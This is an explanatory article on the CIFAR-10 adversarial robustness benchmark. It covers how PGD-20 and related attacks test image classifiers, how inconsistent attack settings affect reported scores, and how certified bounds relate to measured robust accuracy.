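# The CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark under PGD-20: how adversarially trained models are tested and what the numbers show

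## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 test

The CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark tests image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list. It measures how often a classifier still returns the right label after someone has slightly altered the picture to make it fail. Papers that use the benchmark usually give two percentages per model: the share of ordinary test pictures it labels correctly, and the share it still labels correctly under attack, most often a 20-step search called projected gradient descent, or PGD-20. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained in the ordinary way scored 95.01% on ordinary pictures and 0.00% under PGD-20. Networks trained to resist attack do far better under attack and somewhat worse on ordinary pictures. For example, a recent baseline in *Improving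 Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 85.04% on ordinary pictures and 49.12% under attack.

### The dataset

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the images from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and labelled them. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's documentation, gives the standard split: 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each test image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and blind guessing scores 10%. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

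A classifier receives each CIFAR-10 image as a list of 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its pixels. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers normally divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why papers give the size of an attack as a fraction such as 8/255.

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed CIFAR-10 in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which produce images, and it became widely used for classification later.

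### Small changes that flip a label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, and it was usually too faint for a person to notice. On handwritten digits, a network was still 51% accurate under random noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable, while the crafted changes, at a fraction of the noise's strength, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the crafted images.

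*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) begins its explanation with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, and an attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. Each input changes only slightly, but the total shift grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$, the same as changing 96 inputs of average weight from zero to full brightness. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

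### What the attacker may do

Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and what they know about the model. On this benchmark the attack is white-box: the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, which describe how the output responds to each input value. The attacker may add to the image $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ from the set

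$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \varepsilon = 8/255.$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image. All 3,072 values may change at once, each up or down, as long as each changes by at most eight levels and stays between 0 and 255. The images that satisfy this condition form the ℓ∞ ball around $x$. Some papers use $\varepsilon = 0.031$, which is about 7.9/255 and so makes the task very slightly easier for the model, according to the RobustBench website.

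Eight levels is about 3% of the brightness range. A mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, and a flat patch shifted by that amount looks almost the same as before. But even if values are limited to whole levels, each has up to 17 options, which gives on the order of $10^{3780}$ permitted versions of one image.

The test makes sense only if the original label stays correct for every image in the $\varepsilon$-ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, use values of $\varepsilon$ that earlier papers chose with this in mind, but the assumption apparently fails for some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that an attack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked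 data. Their study was small, and the attacks targeted an unusually robust network, so the share may differ for weaker models. If the estimate is about right, a model that classified images as people do would score near 90%.

### The one-step attack

The cheapest way to look for a harmful perturbation is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument:

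$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per colour value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. FGSM then moves each value by the full eight levels in the direction that increases the loss, leaving values with zero gradient unchanged.

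For a two-class linear model, this is the most damaging perturbation in the ball. For a deep network it is a guess, because the gradient describes the loss only near $x$, and the slope may have changed by the end of the step. PGD takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a defended network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20.

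### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with FGSM on handwritten digits, and the error rate under that same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then gave the idea the general form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

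In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss for one image and the current weights. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over images and labels from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the maximum. The whole distribution is not available in practice, so the trainer averages over the 50,000 training images.

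An algorithm for this alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image, using the network as it stands at that moment.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Go on to the next batch, with fresh attacks, since the old ones exploited weights that no longer exist.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although it would change if the weights did. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a smooth function at the worst-case point gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions because they are not smooth everywhere, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

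If the loss were small for every perturbation in $\Delta$, no permitted attack could succeed, but training reduces the loss only at the points that its own attack finds. A weak attack can therefore leave the rest of the ball unprotected. When Mądry and colleagues trained with plain FGSM at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the network adapted to that narrow set of images and showed no robustness to PGD. They trained their main CIFAR-10 model against seven PGD steps of two levels each. Its accuracy was 45.8% under PGD-20 and 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% on unaltered images for the same architecture with ordinary training. Training with ten steps has since become common, and Gonçalves and colleagues use ten in their 2026 baseline.

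### Why a small dataset became the standard

Every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the whole network, which takes about as much computation as a weight update. Shafahi and colleagues therefore estimate that training with a $K$-step attack takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for ten steps, nine times per iteration. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes, or nearly four days, for seven-step adversarial training on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, a far larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, they cite earlier projects that needed 53 and 128 processors.

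Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) wrote in *Fast is better than free* that the computation needed for adversarial training had slowed research, since few groups could scale up to large networks or try out new ideas quickly. CIFAR-10 images are only 32×32 pixels, so a group with one processor could still take part. The even smaller MNIST images of handwritten digits would have needed less computation, but Mądry and colleagues had already reached 89% accuracy on them against their strongest attack, at a larger $\varepsilon$, so MNIST left less room for improvement than CIFAR-10.

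Low computing requirements are a weaker reason to use CIFAR-10 today. The test set is still small, but the leading models now take a lot of computation to train. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. By contrast, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, using a one-step attack from a random starting point and several speed-ups from ordinary training.

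### The usual networks

Most published results come from two families of network. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the output, which keeps deep networks trainable. WideResNet keeps the shortcuts and makes the layers wider. The numbers in its name give depth and then width, so WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times the basic width. Bartoldson and colleagues used WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights in their scaling study.

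A robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which network was tested. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) compares two networks trained with the same ten-step recipe. ResNet-18 reached 80.13% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.94% under a 50-step PGD attack after 1.23 hours of training, while WideResNet-28-10 reached 85.00% and 53.53% after 8.49 hours. The difference under attack was 4.59 percentage points.

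### Three accuracies

Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model returns for image $x$, let $n$ be the number of test images, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

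True robust accuracy is the share that it gets right for every permitted perturbation:

$$A_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{for all } \delta \in \Delta\big].$$

Nobody can check every perturbation, so papers run an attack, which returns one candidate $\delta_i$ per image, and report measured robust accuracy:

$$A_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x_i+\delta_i) = y_i\big].$$

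It follows that $A_{\text{true}} \le A_{\text{attack}} \le A_{\text{clean}}$. The attack may miss a perturbation that causes a misclassification, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

If a model labels nine of ten test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If it still labels five correctly after the attack, its measured robust accuracy is 50%. The attack caused four of the five failures, and the model had already mislabeled the fifth image. That image counts as a failure because the permitted perturbations include leaving an image unchanged. If a better attack later flips one of the five images the model still labeled correctly, its true robust accuracy was at most 40%.

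By the same calculation, the main model of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 1,270 of the 10,000 images before the attack, PGD-20 flipped 4,150, and 4,580 stayed correct. The attack thus succeeded on a little under half of the images the model had classified correctly, which is less than the 54.2% failure rate suggests. A method can also raise robust accuracy partly by correcting ordinary mistakes, without making the model more stable on the images it already classified correctly. This is one reason to read clean and robust accuracy together.

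Many papers now add a third figure from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks submitted models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 list for $\varepsilon = 8/255$. They averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. These robust figures are not interchangeable with PGD-20 scores. For example, the ResNet-18 baseline of Gonçalves and colleagues has 49.12% accuracy under PGD-20 but 44.28% under AutoAttack.

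## The PGD-20 attack, step by step

PGD-20 applies the FGSM step 20 times to each test image, each time recomputing the gradient and using a step size smaller than $\varepsilon$. The "descent" in its name is gradient descent on the negative of the loss, so the attack increases the loss.

### The algorithm

The standard loss for the attack is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. For an original image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a step size $\alpha$, the attack goes as follows:

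1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each colour value of $x$, and clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 255. This gives the starting point $x^0$.
2. Run the network on the current image $x^t$ and compute the cross-entropy loss for label $y$.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the image, which gives one number per colour value. The weights stay fixed.
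4. Keep only the sign of each number.
5. Move each colour value by $\alpha$, upwards if the sign is positive and downwards if it is negative.
6. Clip each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and then to the range from 0 to 255.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the image has moved 20 times.
8. Classify the final image $x^{20}$. If the label is no longer $y$, the attack has succeeded.

In symbols, steps 2 to 6 are

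$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the clipping. Mathematicians call this a projection, because it replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside. Projection onto an arbitrary set can be hard, but here each colour value has its own interval, so the attack can clip the values one at a time. For example, an original value of 3 may end anywhere from 0 to 11, since negative brightness does not exist. The intervals stay centred on the original image. If a programmer centred them on the random starting point by mistake, a value could end up to 16 levels from where it began.

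Attacking all 10,000 test images with 20 steps each takes 200,000 gradient computations, the same number as four passes through the 50,000 training images in ordinary training. This is little enough computation for researchers to attack every model in a paper, which helps explain why they settled on about 20 steps.

### Why the attack keeps only the sign

Each step applies the linear argument behind FGSM to the current image. A small move $d$ changes the loss by roughly $\sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for colour value $i$ and $d_i$ is how far that value moves. Since the ℓ∞ constraint limits each $d_i$ separately, the best choice is to move every value by the full $\alpha$:

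$$\max_{|d_i| \le \alpha} \sum_i g_i d_i = \alpha \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \text{reached at } d_i = \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_i).$$

If three colour values have gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02 and the step is two levels, the sign rule moves them by +2, −2 and +2, for a predicted rise in loss of 1.24. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that the largest move is also two levels, would move them by +2, −0.4 and +0.08, for a predicted rise of 1.04. The raw gradient is the better direction when the constraint limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, as in the ℓ2 version of the benchmark.

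Mądry and colleagues give a more practical reason for taking the sign in their MNIST attack, which is that it makes the step size simpler to choose. When the network classifies an image with great confidence, the gradient can be so small that a fixed multiple of it would hardly change the image. With the sign rule, a step of two levels changes each value by two levels unless its gradient is exactly zero or clipping limits the change.

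Fixed-size steps make the attack less precise. Each step changes a pixel value that barely affects the loss by as much as one that affects it strongly. If the most damaging setting for a pixel value lies inside its allowed interval, the attack tends to jump back and forth across that setting because it cannot take a shorter step.

### One colour value through twenty steps

A colour value of 120, for example, might have a permitted range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117, the step size is two levels and the gradient stays positive throughout, the first five steps take the value through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so clipping returns it to 128. It stays there for the remaining 14 steps, since each one pushes it against the same limit.

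Many papers use a smaller step of 0.003 on the scale from 0 to 1, which equals 0.765 levels. From the same start, the value reaches 127.71 after 14 steps and the upper limit at the fifteenth, leaving only five steps.

In a real attack, the gradient does not keep the same sign, because its sign for one value depends on how the other 3,071 have changed. Suppose it turns negative just after the value reaches the upper limit, so that the lower limit would now do more damage. With two-level steps, the value needs eight steps to cross the whole interval, and 14 remain. With steps of 0.765 levels, it needs 21, and only five remain. A larger step gives the attack more opportunity to reverse a value's direction, while a smaller one lets it settle more precisely.

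### The original CIFAR-10 results

Mądry and colleagues tested their network with the same two-level steps as in training, but took 20 steps instead of seven, starting from a random perturbation. They chose 20 steps for their hardest test because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further. They also tried several transfer attacks and a loss by Carlini and Wagner, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes. A transfer attack computes its perturbations on one network, the source, and applies them to another, so the attacker needs no access to the network under test.

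| Attack | Steps | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | The tested network | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | The tested network | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | The tested network | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 30 | The tested network | 46.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | Separately trained robust copy | 67.0% |
| PGD | 7 | Separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
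| Carlini–Wagner loss | 30 | Separately trained robust copy | 78.7% |
| FGSM | 1 | Copy with ordinary training | 85.6% |
| PGD | 7 | Copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Increasing the attack from seven to 20 steps made the network misclassify another 420 test images. The network had trained against the seven-step attack, so its score under that attack alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 4.2 percentage points.

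The transfer attacks did much less damage. Perturbations from an ordinary network reduced accuracy from 87.3% by less than two points, and those from a robust copy left it above 64%. These results alone would overstate the network's robustness. The benchmark's threat model is white-box, so the relevant accuracy is 45.8%.

### Evidence that 20 steps are enough

A deep network's loss has many peaks over the 3,072-dimensional ball that PGD searches, so the attack can stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD 20 times on the same image, starting from a different random point in the ball each time, and plotted the loss at each step. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps. The final values were also similar, especially on CIFAR-10.

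They then took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image, continuing until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

The runs had found different peaks in the loss. The final images were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. At the midpoint between two peaks, the loss was lower than at either peak but still well above its value at a random point. Apparently the ball contains many harmful perturbations of about equal strength, and it makes little difference which one the attack finds.

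From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly higher peaks than PGD. If the conjecture held, a network that resisted PGD would resist every first-order attack. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though unlimited computation might. Since nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, they considered these attacks universal for current practice.

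They also acknowledged that the ball could still contain isolated peaks with a much higher loss, which random restarts would be unlikely to find. Another limit is that all 100,000 runs used the same method. Their similar results show that PGD's result hardly depends on where it starts, but not that a different first-order method would do no better. If a network's gradients point PGD in poor directions, they may well do so from every start.

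The loss also doesn't always determine whether the network classifies an image correctly. With ten classes, the network must be right if it gives the correct label more than half the probability (a loss below 0.69) and wrong if it gives that label less than a tenth (a loss above 2.30). Between these values, the outcome depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. Two runs of the attack can therefore end at almost the same loss on an image even if only one of them makes the network misclassify it.

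The results of a public contest show this gap. In *cifar10 challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack a network that they had trained by the approach in their paper. They kept its weights secret until December 2017. On the released network, a single run of PGD-20 left 47.04% accuracy. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, which lowered accuracy to 45.21%. This attack succeeded on about 180 more images than the single run. The restarts may account for most of the difference by finding perturbations that the single run missed, but the leaderboard does not give the step size of either entry, so other settings may also have contributed.

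Restarts lowered accuracy more on handwritten digits. The group's companion page, *mnist challenge*, lists 92.52% accuracy under one run of a 100-step attack and 89.62% with 50 restarts. A different method by Zheng reduced the released CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.71%, half a percentage point below PGD with restarts. That result fits the conjecture fairly well if one compares the method with restarted PGD rather than with a single run.

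### One name, several tests

The name "PGD-20" specifies the number of steps and very little else. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly weights clean accuracy against stability under attack. They tested it with 20 steps of 0.003 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Those steps add up to 0.060, but the $\varepsilon$-ball is 0.062 wide, so a colour value that starts at one edge cannot reach the other, even if the gradient never changes sign.

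That shortfall is small. From a uniform random start, only about 3% of values begin too far from the opposite edge to reach it, and they miss by at most half a level. The lack of spare steps for changing direction limits the attack more.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) use the label PGD-20 for three versions of the attack with different step sizes in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They study friendly adversarial training, which stops the training attack soon after it has fooled the network. They use steps of 2/255 to compare training with different values of $\varepsilon$, 0.003 to choose when the training attack should stop, and 0.007 to show how a network's inner layers represent attacked images.

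In their 2026 experiments, Gonçalves and colleagues set the step size to $\varepsilon/10$, or 0.8 levels. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a closely related attack, the basic iterative method, with a step size of $0.15\varepsilon$ in most experiments and 20 steps in its white-box tests.

| Test | $\varepsilon$ in levels | Step in levels | Distance covered by 20 steps | Distance ÷ ball width |
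|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Zhang, Xing and colleagues | 7.9 | 0.765 | 15.3 | 0.97 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, different values of $\varepsilon$ | 8 | 2 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, stopping rule | 8 | 0.765 | 15.3 | 0.96 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, inner layers | 7.9 | 1.785 | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 1.0 |
| *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 8 | 1.2 | 24 | 1.5 |

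Mądry and colleagues report 45.8% for their defence under an attack with steps of two pixel levels, whereas the TRADES paper gives 47.04% for it under an attack with smaller steps. The weaker attack may explain the difference of 1.24 points, but the comparison may not show how much step size alone changes the score of one fixed network.

That reading is probably wrong, and the 1.24-point gap is weak evidence about step size. The 47.04% figure had been on the *cifar10 challenge* leaderboard since December 2017, as the released network's score under the contest's own 20-step attack. Two attacks with different settings would rarely both leave exactly 4,704 images correctly classified, so Zhang, Xing and colleagues may have copied the number instead of measuring it again. The released network also seems to differ from the one in the original paper. It scored 55.55% under FGSM, against 56.1% for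 the paper's network, and FGSM has almost no settings that could explain the difference.

This hardly matters for the main claim of the TRADES paper. TRADES scored 56.61%, a lead of more than nine points, which is several times larger than the differences between settings that papers usually report. Smaller leads are less secure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report 46.13% for friendly adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, against 45.80% for standard adversarial training. They took the second figure from an earlier paper and say they followed its test procedure, but a lead of 0.33 points over a copied figure is still weak evidence of better robustness. Their evidence on clean accuracy, 89.34% against 87.30%, does not depend on the attack.

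Copying results from other papers can also produce inconsistent numbers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list 55.47% accuracy for TRADES after 100 steps and credit the TRADES paper, which reports 56.43% after 1,000 steps. A longer attack with the same settings should normally reduce accuracy at least as much, so these numbers almost certainly come from different tests.

### What more steps change

The effect of the number of steps is easier to study because several papers report both short and long attacks on the same network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues found that going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43% for their more robust network and from 49.14% to 48.90% for the other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that going from 20 to 100 steps lowered their networks' accuracy by 0.30 to 1.35 percentage points.

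Gonçalves and colleagues report larger drops. Their ResNet-18 baseline's accuracy fell from 49.12% at 20 steps to 47.51% at 100, and their WideResNet-34-10 baseline's fell from 51.58% to 49.83%. They also tested a WideResNet trained with TRADES and fitted with their own module, which rescales the signals inside the network. Its accuracy fell from 58.19% to 55.12% over the same increase in steps.

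The TRADES paper used steps of almost the same size and found the attack nearly finished after 20, so small steps alone cannot explain why 20 were too few here. Presumably the shape of the loss around each image differs between networks, and the attack needs more steps on some than on others. Whatever the cause, 20 steps may not be enough for a new defence even if they were enough for an older one.

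The longer attack can also change the order of close results. Gonçalves and colleagues compared their module with several existing ones, including CIFS, which suppresses unreliable channels inside the network, and EMFF, which estimates how uncertain its features are. On ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, CIFS scored 51.30% and EMFF 51.04% after 20 steps. After 100 steps, EMFF was ahead, with 49.63% to CIFS's 49.45%.

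### Other choices behind the score

The configuration file in the code that Madry and colleagues released with their contest has five main attack settings: $\varepsilon$, the number of steps, the step size, whether to use a random start, and the loss. Researchers make several other choices when they write the rest of the test.

The attack can start from the original image, the image plus faint noise, or a random point in the ball. During training, TRADES adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a pixel level. Its training attack maximises the difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. Without noise, that difference and its gradient would both be zero at the start, so the attack would never move. A PGD-20 test with cross-entropy does not have this problem, so it can start at the original image. From there, it takes 11 steps of 0.003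 to reach the edge of the ball.

With several restarts, a researcher should count an image as a failure if any run makes the network misclassify it. Averaging accuracy over the runs would give a higher number and would not measure robustness to the worst perturbation found. Gonçalves and colleagues applied a similar rule across different attacks, counting an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly both unaltered and under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and a Carlini–Wagner attack. Their ResNet-18 baseline scored 46.05%, compared with 47.51% under the strongest single attack in the set.

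Within a run, the usual algorithm classifies only the last image, but a step that overshoots a peak in the loss can undo an earlier success. All 20 images lie in the permitted ball, so a stricter test may count a failure if the network misclassifies any of them. This test cannot raise the measured accuracy, and it adds little computation because the attack already runs the network on each intermediate image. A middle option is to keep the image with the highest loss.

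Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance. In training mode it computes these statistics from the current batch of images, and in evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training. If an attack runs with the network in training mode, the gradients for each image depend on the other images in the batch. The resulting perturbations may then work less well in evaluation mode, which people normally use.

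Input normalisation can cause a larger error. Many networks first subtract a mean from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a programmer applies $\varepsilon = 8/255$ after this division, the attacker can change each original pixel value by only two levels instead of eight. It is safest to treat normalisation as the first layer of the network and attack the pixels before it.

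Finally, some tests use only part of the test set, whereas the contest required all 10,000 images. At an accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images, compared with 0.5 points with the full set.

### How to read a reported PGD-20 figure

- Find $\varepsilon$ and the pixel scale. Scores at 8/255 and 0.031 are nearly comparable, but a score at 4/255 belongs to a much easier test.
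- Multiply the step size by 20 and compare the result with $2\varepsilon$. If the two are about equal, the attack has little room to change direction, and a longer run is worth looking for.
- Look for a score at 100 steps or more on the same network. A drop of more than about a point means that 20 steps had not finished the job.
- Check whether the attack used a random start, how many restarts it had, and whether one success in any run was enough to count as a failure.
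- Check that the attack used the tested network's own gradients and the correct labels. A transfer attack that does more damage than the white-box attack is a warning that something is wrong with the gradients.
- See who attacked the baseline. If the authors copied its score from another paper, a lead of one or two points may come from the test settings.
- Look for the number of test images, and for released code that settles the batch-normalisation mode, the input scaling and the choice of final image.

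## What theory says a robust-accuracy figure can mean

A PGD-20 score summarises thousands of separate searches, one per test image. When a search finds an image that the threat model permits and the model mislabels, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that image. An adversarial example may still exist when the search finds none, because each search visits only 21 of the roughly $10^{3780}$ permitted images, counting the starting point.

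Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and readers cannot tell from the score alone how large the gap is.

### A model with an exact answer

For a two-class linear model the truth is easy to compute, because the FGSM step is already the worst perturbation. Let the score be $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, and let its sign decide the class. For an image in the positive class, the lowest possible score under attack is

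$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) = s(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The image is robust exactly when its score is larger than $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. (Clipping to the valid brightness range can only make the drop smaller.)

With three inputs and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 0.031, the worst attack lowers a score of 0.32 to 0.289, so the label stays the same. The attack can change the label only for images with scores below 0.031.

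A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing one input can move the score by only 0.0003, but changing all of them together can move it by 0.96. That is enough to lower a score of 0.5 to −0.46, which flips the label.

Random noise of the same size, which moves each input up or down by 8/255, typically shifts this model's score by only about 0.017 because most of the changes cancel. The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. If every test image had a score of 0.5, the model would have 100% accuracy under random noise even though its true robust accuracy was zero.

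### Why deep networks are harder

Most networks on this benchmark contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is linear and the worst perturbation is easy to find. But perturbations do switch units. If 100 units can each be on or off somewhere in the ball of allowed perturbations, there are up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, and the worst perturbation may lie in any of them.

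Computing exact robust accuracy for ℓp balls, including the ℓ∞ ball, is NP-hard even for single-layer neural networks, as Croce and colleagues note. This means that no known algorithm can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) adds that even approximating robust accuracy is hard. These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out an exact answer for a particular network and image.

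Complete verifiers are programs that use branch and bound to determine whether any perturbation within the allowed ball can change a network's prediction. They first quickly compute a limit on how far the scores can move within the ball. If that limit doesn't settle the question, they split the problem in two, with one unit fixed on in one half and off in the other, and try again on each half. The number of pieces can double with each round of splitting, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes that verifiers still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time.

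The usual alternative is to run several attacks and, as with restarts, count an image as a failure if any of them flips it. Suppose a model labels ten images correctly, one attack flips images 1, 2 and 3, and another flips images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but together they show that at least five images are vulnerable, so the bound falls to 50%. Reporting the lower of the two scores would have left it at 70%. For any set of $K$ attacks,

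$$A_{\text{true}} \le A_{\text{combined}} \le \min_{k} A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the accuracy under attack $k$ alone. AutoAttack works this way, giving each of its four attacks only the images that the earlier ones failed to flip. The combined figure is still only an upper bound. On one network, Croce and colleagues lowered accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% by restarting one of the four attacks 30 times.

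### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the label a model gives an image. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a model can be robust on an image without anyone having a proof.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the proof method that needs the least computation for ordinary networks. It replaces each colour value with the interval of values the attacker may choose, then works out the lowest and highest possible output of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified as robust.

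IBP treats units as independent even when they depend on one another. Suppose two units both output the same input value, which may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything unless the network was trained to keep them narrow. Certified training does this by including the intervals in the training loss.

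RobustBench lists one model trained for verification, a five-layer network. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. Of the 10,000 test images, 3,224 have a proof of robustness and another 40 withstood the attack but have no proof. The true robust accuracy must therefore lie between 32.24% and 32.64%, whereas an attack alone would give only the upper bound.

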